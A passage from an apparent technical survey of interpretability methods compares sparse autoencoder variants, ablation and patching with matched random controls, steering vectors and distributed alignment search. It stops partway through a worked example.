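BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents. It favors a latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model over one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, so it might crowd out real chat-specific latents. In a test of this, choosing the top latents separately for each model produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and no more latents that passed latent scaling. The bias therefore doesn't seem to explain why BatchTopK found so few. The low count also depends on the strict cutoff for Δ. On Gemma, 979 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 L1 latents.

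Minder's team also tested whether the latents matter to the chat model's behavior. They took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's usual ones, using KL divergence. For both crosscoders, adding every latent reduced the divergence by 78% over the first nine tokens of a response.

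They then took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. But when they ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half came close to BatchTopK's result. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained latents that matter to chat behavior, but Δ did not help find them.

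The latents don't account for everything that chat training changed. Adding all of them reduced the divergence over full responses by only 59%, and the crosscoders' reconstruction errors contained at least as much of the difference between the models. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model uses in new contexts.

Changing the objective alone could not show whether the chat-only latents were artifacts of L1 or real latents that BatchTopK had missed. Latent scaling showed that most of them were artifacts by finding the supposedly missing concepts in the base model's activations. Without a direct check like this, a disagreement between two tools shows only that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

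### What each kind of SAE assumes about concepts

Two SAEs can also disagree because the model's concepts suit one encoder better than the other. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out where in activation space a latent can fire in each kind of SAE. A latent can represent a single concept only if that region matches the concept's shape.

| SAE | Where a latent can fire | What this assumes about concepts |
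|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from all the others. |
| TopK | Where its response is among the k largest | Concepts lie in different directions and need equal numbers of latents. |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Distance separates concepts. |

The team designed SpaDE. Its encoder measures the distance from an activation to each of a set of learned points, then gives the nearest points positive weights that sum to 1. The number of points with a positive weight can vary between inputs.

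A flat boundary limits what a ReLU latent can detect. Suppose a model stores temperature along a line, with cold at 1, mild at 2 and hot at 3. A ReLU latent fires either above some cutoff or below it, so it can pick out hot or cold but not mild alone. A SpaDE latent centered at 2 can fire only on mild.

The team confirmed this with clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 of 1 on a cluster far from the origin, but their F1 never exceeded about 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both clusters, while SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on each.

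A second experiment tested the effect of TopK's fixed number of active latents, k. Five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a k that suited the lowest-dimensional cluster was too small for the rest. The other SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. The experiment didn't include BatchTopK, but it should have less of this problem because it fixes only the average number of active latents.

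Similar differences appeared in trained networks. The team trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar, then trained SAEs on their activations. The k that TopK needed varied by part of speech. SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents were less accurate. On DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE also had the best latents for ten image classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as French horns and gas pumps.

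The comparison somewhat favors SpaDE. The synthetic data had the properties the team designed SpaDE to handle, and every experiment used concepts that exclude one another, as image classes do. Language model features often occur together, and SpaDE may do less well on them. It can also split one concept into needlessly specialized latents.

If SpaDE has a latent for mild temperatures and a JumpReLU SAE doesn't, that is no reason to call SpaDE's latent an artifact, because JumpReLU couldn't have found it. This holds even if SpaDE isn't the best SAE. Agreement between ReLU and JumpReLU adds little evidence that a pattern is real, because both require flat boundaries. All four SAEs also have linear decoders and encourage sparsity, so even a pattern that all of them find could come from those shared choices.

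### Dictionary size

Latents in a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent information that a smaller SAE misses, or represent the same information differently. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguished these cases by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A latent is novel if adding it improves the reconstruction. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented the information, which is then added to the reconstruction twice.

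"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so the paper uses cosine similarity to estimate which latents in a larger SAE add information to a smaller one. Latents with a best match below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added to it. By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel. One of them fired on "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fired, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.589, twice the rise for the larger SAE (0.293). The smallest SAE was therefore missing information, and its lack of a "make sure" latent is not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

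The other latents in the larger SAE can relate to those in the smaller one in two ways. In feature splitting, one general latent becomes several specific ones. An earlier study found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger SAE. In composition, several latents merge into one. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes independently. An SAE with six latents can represent each color and each shape, so a blue square needs two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can represent every combination, so a blue square needs only one. Because training rewards sparsity, the larger SAE may learn a "blue square" latent even if the model never treats blue squares as a unit.

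Leask's team looked for composition in GPT-2 by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE broke each direction down into about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, was split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, versus 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

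This is good evidence that many latents in the large SAE share meaningful parts. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something missing from its listed parts. A meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, so it may have artifacts of its own. The safest conclusion is that no dictionary size gives the model's true units. Before claiming that a latent is a basic unit, a researcher should check whether it also appears in both smaller and larger dictionaries.

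### Sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that allowing too few latents to fire changes what the latents mean. Researchers usually treat the number of active latents only as a trade-off, in which fewer are easier to read but reconstruct activations less well.

Their smallest test had five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One of them, feature 0, tended to occur with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five correctly. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included some of feature 0, even though the researchers started this SAE at the correct solution. When feature 0 tended not to occur with the others, those four latents included a negative amount of it.

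A simple calculation shows why. Suppose feature A is present, feature B accompanies it with probability q, and the SAE can activate only A's latent. Both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions a and b. If the latent's direction is a + tb, the expected squared error is

q(1 − t)² + (1 − q)t²

which is smallest at t = q. For q = 0.5, mixing in half of B reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.25. If the SAE's offset already adds p times b to every reconstruction, the best t becomes q − p, which is negative when B accompanies A less often than that. A latent for French poetry could then contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, an example that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use.

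In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, allowing only 5 active latents damaged every latent. Allowing 18 also produced some mixed latents but left many correct. With the same limit of 5, the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned the wrong features, so choosing between them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would favor the wrong one.

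Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain pieces of the same features have more similar decoder directions, and in the synthetic data this average was lowest at the correct number of active latents. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and sparse probing performance also peaked at around 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so their latents may mix features.

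The measure is better at ruling out too few active latents than at finding the best number. On layer 5 of Gemma, its curve was nearly flat over a wide range. On layer 12, the lowest point was around 200 active latents for BatchTopK but 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The best number may also differ between latents. At 750 active latents on layer 12, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others mixed more features.

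Changing the number of active latents may not be enough to expose feature absorption, such as a "mammal" latent that doesn't fire on pigs because a "pig" latent fires instead. The training objectives of ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all favor absorption, so agreement among these SAEs can't rule it out. A Matryoshka SAE is a more useful comparison because its smallest group of latents has to reconstruct the activations for pigs on its own, and that group may not include a pig latent. A probe trained on labeled mammals is a more direct test. If it identifies pigs as mammals from the same activations, the SAE probably caused the gap.

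### Comparing SAE families by causal effects

Two studies from 2026 compared families of SAEs by ablating their latents. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose latents that each stand for a single token, which makes it clear which latents from different SAEs should correspond. They ablated each latent where it fired and measured the change in the model's score for that token. They also read predictions directly from the edited layer and counted the token as recovered if its rank stayed within twice its original value. A high recovery rate suggests that other information in that layer makes the latent redundant.

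| Model | SAE family | Layers where ablation lowers the token's score | Tokens that recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope (TopK, converted to JumpReLU) | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
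| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope (TopK, converted to JumpReLU) | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

The main effect held up well across families. Ablation lowered the token's score more than matched controls did in 178 of 208 layers. Redundancy was much less consistent. On Gemma-3-1B, these latents appear mostly redundant and rarely necessary when using only Gemma Scope, but more important when using BatchTopK.

The reported Llama Scope results come only from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, while the other families' results come from other models. The high recovery rates could therefore be due to the models, although the abstract presents the contrast with Llama Scope as a difference between families on the same base model.

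Cho and colleagues made two more controlled comparisons. For 627 pairs of latents matched by token on the two smaller Gemma models, ablating the BatchTopK latent affected later layers more than ablating the Gemma Scope one. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, where only the activation function differed, JumpReLU latents were more necessary than TopK latents. They argue from these opposite results that the training recipe must matter. That is plausible, but BatchTopK and TopK are different methods, and the second comparison covers one layer and 142 cases.

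The other study, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), compared three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It used four tasks whose instructions or examples are in the prompt, selected latents that fired on at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly, and ablated them all together. Each cell gives the number of latents ablated and the accuracy that remained, starting from 100%.

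| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a sequence earlier | 5 latents, 95.7% | 5 latents, 65.1% | 4 latents, 64.3% |
| Give the label assigned to certain words | 25 latents, 76.5% | 9 latents, 18.4% | 14 latents, 19.9% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 78 latents, 71.3% | 22 latents, 47.1% | 20 latents, 17.9% |
| Translate a word | 27 latents, 89.9% | 14 latents, 72.9% | 16 latents, 66.0% |

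Ablating same-sized sets of similarly active latents left average accuracy between 92% and 99%. The results from all three SAEs therefore support the claim that a small set of latents contributes to each task, but the number of latents and the size of their effect differ between SAEs. The ReLU SAE's sets were often larger but had a smaller effect.

The SAEs also differ in how much the tasks appear to have in common. The largest overlap between two tasks' sets of latents, measured as the share of their combined latents that belong to both, was 0.40 for TopK and 0.36 for Matryoshka but 0.13 for ReLU. A researcher with only the ReLU SAE might conclude that Gemma handles these tasks mostly separately. For a test of facts about cities and countries, a procedure that searches for the latents needed to edit the fact selected 12,900 in the ReLU SAE and 2,828 in the TopK SAE. The number of latents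 behind a behavior is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the model's mechanism is.

### Changing the model

Repeating an experiment on GPT-2, Gemma and Llama tests whether a finding generalizes, but it doesn't replace changing the tool, because a tool that creates a pattern in one model can create it in every model. In all five comparisons by Minder and colleagues, between half and nearly all of the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents were false. A researcher who kept the L1 penalty and changed only the models would have found the same artifact in three model families.

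A failure to replicate doesn't prove that the tool is at fault, since models can differ. In Cho's study, 91% of GPT-2's single-token latents were in its first layer, while Gemma's were spread over the first five. The difference could come from the models or from the SAEs, which used ReLU for GPT-2 and JumpReLU for Gemma. To find out which, a researcher would need to train both kinds of SAE on both models. If the concentration in the first layer appeared in GPT-2 with both kinds of SAE, it would probably be a property of GPT-2. If it appeared in both models but only with ReLU, the SAE would be the more likely source.

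Looking for a pattern in networks that aren't transformers is a broader test of its generality. For example, a recurrent network without attention heads could show whether the pattern requires attention. But an SAE trained on that network with the same objective would have the same biases.

### Choosing a swap

A useful tool swap changes the assumption that could have produced the finding and keeps everything else as similar as possible. Comparing two SAEs that differ in that assumption is more informative than comparing five that share it.

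| Suspected cause | Useful swap | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty on the size of latents or decoder directions | BatchTopK in place of L1 | Data, dictionary size, average number of active latents |
| The same number of active latents for every token | BatchTopK or JumpReLU in place of TopK | Data, dictionary size, average number of active latents |
| Flat boundaries between concepts | SpaDE or another distance-based encoder | Data, dictionary size |
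| Splitting, merging or missing latents | Several dictionary sizes, with stitching | Data, SAE type, average number of active latents |
| Mixing caused by too few active latents | A range of sparsity levels | Data, SAE type, dictionary size |
| Absorption | A Matryoshka SAE or a probe trained on labels | The model's activations |

As with new seeds, the researcher should decide in advance whether the same latent, subspace or function has to reappear. For example, a single refusal latent might split into several latents for different kinds of harmful request.

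If the pattern vanishes, the researcher can look for it directly in the activations, as latent scaling does. It's also worth checking that the new tool could have detected it. One way is to add an artificial feature of the same shape, frequency and strength to the activations and retrain both tools. If the new tool misses the artificial feature too, the fact that it missed the original pattern is not evidence of an artifact.

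## Ablate and patch the model, with matched random controls

A pattern can appear with every tool a researcher tries even if the model doesn't use it. To support the claim that the model does use it, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes too.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, a 2026 workshop paper, shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. Its model is a small MLP that forecasts a stock index fund's implied volatility (the size of future price swings implied by option prices). The inputs are exactly defined quantities, such as moneyness (how an option's strike price compares with the current price) and skew (how implied volatility differs between high and low strikes). SAEs with different seeds consistently produced latents for the same five families of concepts. Probes on the latents also predicted four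 quantities other than moneyness, with R² between 0.27 and 0.49 on new data.

The paper then patched single latents and compared the change in the forecast with the change from patching random latents. The moneyness latents had 4.49 times the effect of their random baseline, while the other four families had no more effect than theirs. Seeds and probes would have suggested that the model uses five concepts, but single-latent patching supported only one.

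The model may still use the other four, because a concept spread over several latents can remain after one is removed. When the paper patched latents in pairs, moneyness and the previous period's skew interacted more strongly than random pairs did (p = 0.030). Skew may therefore affect the forecast in combination with moneyness.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behavior if removing it changes the behavior. Researchers test this by ablating the component or by patching in its state from a run that lacks the behavior. The component is sufficient if patching its state from a run that shows the behavior into one that doesn't makes the behavior appear.

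A node can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. In the earlier two-node network, either node is enough to make the output 1, so each is sufficient, but neither is necessary when both are on. If the output required both nodes, each would be necessary but not sufficient.

Whole-state patching needs no fitting, since it copies everything at a chosen location. The result means little unless that location is small. Copying the residual stream at every token of one layer always reproduces the other run's output, because later layers have no other input.

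### Choosing the value, the token and the measure

An intervention without fitting takes five steps:

1. Name the unit and the tokens at which to change it.
2. Choose a replacement value: zero, the unit's average, or its value on another input (resampling).
3. Choose an output measure that captures the claimed behavior.
4. Draw random controls that match the edit in size and in whatever else could explain the effect.
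5. Run everything on inputs that played no part in choosing the unit, and report the effect next to those of the controls.

The replacement value matters more than it seems to. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four chat models judge statements as true or false, using pairs that differ in one fact. Suppose a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner. With m as the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a, setting the neuron to v amounts to a dose of

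λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

In an invented example, a neuron has the value 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which pushes it four times as far from the midpoint toward "false" as a real false statement does. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove. Replacing it with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0 on both. Average values aren't always this safe, because a pair with a small contrast can still get a large dose. With a resampled value, the dose depends on the other input.

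The average is therefore usually a better choice for neurons and attention heads. Zero makes more sense for most SAE latents, since they are off on most tokens, but it suits dense latents less well.

The choice of token can also distort a comparison. Researchers often measure a latent's effect at the token where it fires most strongly, but Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, so that their latents corresponded, and varied one training choice at a time. A latent fired most strongly on the same token in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% by chance. Differences between SAEs on particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects when Noël measured each SAE at its own tokens. Noël detected no such differences when measuring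 all six at the same tokens. Excluding special tokens, or dividing the effect by the size of the edit, could also reverse a comparison.

### Choosing the random controls

Any edit to a network may damage it, so an intervention's effect means little unless compared with that of a similar random intervention.

| Random control | What it matches | What could still explain a win over it |
|---|---|---|
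| Random direction of the same length | Size of the edit | Later layers hardly respond to most random directions. |
| Random direction among those of greatest variance | Size, and the part of the space that activations mostly use | The model responds to many learned directions. |
| Another latent's decoder direction, added at the same tokens | Size, tokens and dictionary | The tested direction affects many behaviors. |
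| Other latents with similar firing | Frequency and average value | The control latents concern unrelated content. |
| Components of the same number and type | Amount of the network removed | The tested components matter for every task. |

To match latents on frequency, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) ranks them by how often they fire and pairs each tested latent with the closest unused control. It drops any tested latent that has no control within a set distance. A limit of 5 percentile points kept 55% of the pairs and nearly removed the difference in frequency, while a limit of 20 kept 86% of the pairs but matched frequency less closely. To match a set of latents on size, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random latents until their combined contribution is about as long as that of the tested set.

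The number of control sets limits how strong a conclusion an ablation can support. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 latents that seemed to help a model correct itself when steering had pushed it off course. The self-correction rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the rate was 4.2% after ablating latents matched in frequency and size. This pattern is expected if the 26 latents contribute to self-correction, but the experiment had only three control sets, and ranking the tested set against three others can't give a p-value below 0.25.

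### Circuits that matter for every task

A circuit can beat a random control without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) on five models and six tasks, including addition, science questions and indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task from the earlier GPT-2 experiments with frozen decoders. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP block mattered. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% in at least half of the examples.

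They then zeroed the circuit. As a control, they zeroed a random set of other components with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and calculated

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / ordinary accuracy

Most circuits did well on this test, with Boolean logic the main exception. But ablating another task's circuit often reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as ablating its own. The table gives results for two ways of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP. Consistency is the median share of a single example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Specificity is the drop in accuracy on a task, in points, from ablating its own circuit minus the drop from ablating other tasks' circuits.

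| Unit | Method | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. SAE latents on Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which probably do work that any task needs.

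The circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. For heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had only 0.23.

A random control set is hard to match exactly when the circuit leaves few blocks to draw from. More than 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits for Gemma 2 were MLP blocks, and the 2B model has only 26 of these. Anyone claiming that a circuit explains one task should also ablate the circuits of other tasks, which requires no matching.

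### When ablation misses something important

In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads called name movers help produce the right name in the IOI task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

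Gong's team looks for backup heads by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers also ablated. They then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. The team also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that were at a similar depth to the name movers and did similar damage when ablated. Ablating these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUROC of 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

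Ahmad and colleagues doubt that such components switch on at all. They found neurons that already work against the model's verdict in the intact model, in proportion to the strength of the main signal. A downstream unit's contribution to the verdict follows

E(λ) = c + γλ

where c is a constant and γ is negative for a unit that opposes the signal. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach fitted the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

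Both processes may occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle (2026)* removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one by one. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew, and other heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Under either account, the drop in output understates what the removed heads contributed.

When several pathways can each produce a behavior on their own, ablating only one runs into the same problem, even if the others don't compensate. Ablating them together solves this, but no one can test every combination. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

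Sometimes an ablation has no effect because the latent was already inactive. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) ablated the latents in a degraded SAE that best matched 22 known features, and 17 of the ablations had no effect. Those 17 latents had never fired on their matching features, though one had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature. Researchers should check that a latent is active before they interpret the effect of removing it.

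### When any large edit would do

Large edits can produce false positives. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, trained three language models on invented medical notes that contained names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. For each kind of detail and each of three layers, they chose the SAE latent whose edit most reduced the log-probability of the memorized text. The edit subtracted twice the latent's contribution, which reversed its sign. Of the 36 edits, 17 clearly lowered the log-probability, which is the usual standard for success.

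A detail can become less probable and still be the model's first choice, so the team also required its tokens to fall in the ranking of possible next tokens. Both drops had to be at least five times as large as those from random directions of the same length at the same tokens. One edit passed, and three would have passed if the threshold had been twice the random effect.

The result also depended on how the random directions were chosen. One latent in layer 8 of Llama suppressed names much better than random directions drawn from the whole space. But when the team used the decoder directions of 20 other latents as controls, 14 had a larger effect than the chosen latent, and in layer 20 of Gemma all 20 did.

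The edit for names at layer 16 of Llama passed, so the standard can be met. None of the 20 other decoder directions had a comparable effect, and accuracy on general and medical questions changed by at most one point. Two edits that failed the test lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points. The successful edit's effect on log-probability was about 1,995 times that of the random edit, mainly because the random effect was so close to zero. Researchers should report both effects as well as their ratio.

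### Steering against random directions

A common way to build a steering vector is to average the differences in activations between paired examples with and without a behavior. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built such vectors for seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models. Across 109 steering settings, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer on new questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Raj compared them with random directions of the same length, vectors built from the same pairs with randomly swapped labels, and random directions scaled to disturb unrelated predictions as much as the steering vectors did. The average effect of each control was close to zero.

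That average can be small even when individual random directions have large effects, because a direction is as likely as its opposite and their effects can cancel. The spread is more informative. Against at least one of the controls, Raj's vectors beat the 97.5th percentile in only 72.5% of settings.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined the spread for an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B. They scaled every direction to disturb predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. The real vector had an effect of 4.23.

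| Random directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the space | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Within the eight directions of greatest variance | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Same pairs, random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The best 5% of ordinary random directions therefore had more than half the real vector's effect, and the other two kinds came closer still.

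The control with random signs has a flaw, because a quarter of its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real vector. All four that beat it were above 0.8. More pairs wouldn't help. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the direction of the real vector, the typical cosine is about

typical size of dᵢ·u / typical length of dᵢ

Both quantities shrink at the same rate as the researcher averages over more pairs, so the number of pairs cancels. If a steering vector fails to beat this control, that is weak evidence against it unless the researcher also reports the cosines.

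A single random direction isn't a safe baseline either. The one in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 points at the two highest strengths, though the intended directions shifted it much more. Flexible methods need their own baseline, since *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that even random directions and single neurons could often steer a model once the method adapted the strength to the context.

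A vector can also outperform random directions for reasons unrelated to the concept it is named after. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), vectors had a standardized effect of 4.94 relative to random ones on multiple-choice questions, but about zero when the answer labels were reversed. The effect would have stayed the same if the vectors tracked only meaning and reversed if they tracked only the label, so they probably tracked a mixture of the two. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a stricter test for content, in which a "Paris" direction must raise words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, a "Tokyo" direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither.

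### What a controlled effect supports

If ablating a latent changes the intended output far more than ablating well-matched controls does, that output depends on what the latent contributes, at least on the kind of input tested. The latent still may not be the only unit, or the natural one, for describing the mechanism. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated latents in SAEs for two vision models, then ablated their closest matches in SAEs with other seeds. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, only 12% to 70% of pairs changed the output in nearly the same way. None did when the second SAE had random decoder directions. The ablation effects are real, but many are specific to how one SAE divides up the activations.

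Steering is weaker evidence than ablation because it shows what the model can respond to, not what it normally relies on. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Llama toward translating into Spanish and Qwen toward the past tense. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations with and without the task. When scaled to that typical difference, they did little. Copying in the model's real activation at the steered layer and token had less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers. These results make it hard to accept the argument in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) that successful steering would confirm the true label of an SAE latent.

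In Llama, other directions of the same length didn't work as well, so a random control would have supported the claim that the direction mattered, even though the vector didn't recreate the state the model normally uses. Such unusual states might also mislead researchers who use interventions that train the edited subspace.

Shih's team got better evidence from a task with known rules. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, then edited its internal record of the current state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after equivalent edits in random subspaces. When they changed the move, the answer changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model toward one answer. This last test requires knowing the rule the model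 should follow, and nobody knows that rule for most language tasks.

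## Check interventions that are themselves fitted

When researchers don't know the rule a model follows, they can guess one and use distributed alignment search (DAS) to train an edit that makes the model behave as the guess predicts. Because the edit is trained to produce this behavior, it often will, so its success is weaker evidence about the model than the success of an edit that wasn't fitted.

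### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm with its intermediate variables, then chooses one variable and one location in the network that might hold it. The method goes as follows:

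1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the states b and s at the chosen location.
2. Rotate both states onto a new set of perpendicular axes.
3. Replace the base state's values on the first k axes with the source's values, and rotate back.
4. Finish the base run from the edited state.
5. Work out what the algorithm would return for the base input if the chosen variable had its value from the source input.
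6. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's output matches the algorithm's more often, leaving the network's own weights alone.

When k is 1, the rotation amounts to a choice of one direction d of length 1, and the edited state is

b + (d·(s − b))d

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new input pairs on which the edited network gives the algorithm's answer.

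A tiny network from the paper shows why the rotation helps. It computes "p and q" from inputs that are 1 for true and 0 for false, using two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose that only q is true in the base input and both p and q are true in the source. An algorithm that stores p separately should switch to "true" when p takes its source value. Copying h₁ alone from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". But the hidden units are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, one axis holds p exactly, and copying its value from the source gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

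Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with DAS on two tasks. In the first, a network classified whether two pairs of objects were alike, with the objects matching in both pairs or in neither. In the second, a language model classified whether one sentence followed from another, and the proposed variable was whether one word entailed another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace for that variable contained separate representations of the two words. The perfect score was therefore compatible with a network that stored both words but had not yet computed the relation between them.

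*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory behind DAS as a foundation for this kind of interpretability. The theory defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, but a researcher who uses DAS still searches a large space for an edit that changes the output. DAS can find a direction that hardly varies when the model runs normally but changes the model's answer when edited, just as a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

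### A patch that imitates the real pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built the simplest example of this, a network with three hidden units. The input x sets the units to (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 also holds the input, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input but would affect the output if it changed.

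Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, and patch different directions:

| Patched direction | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
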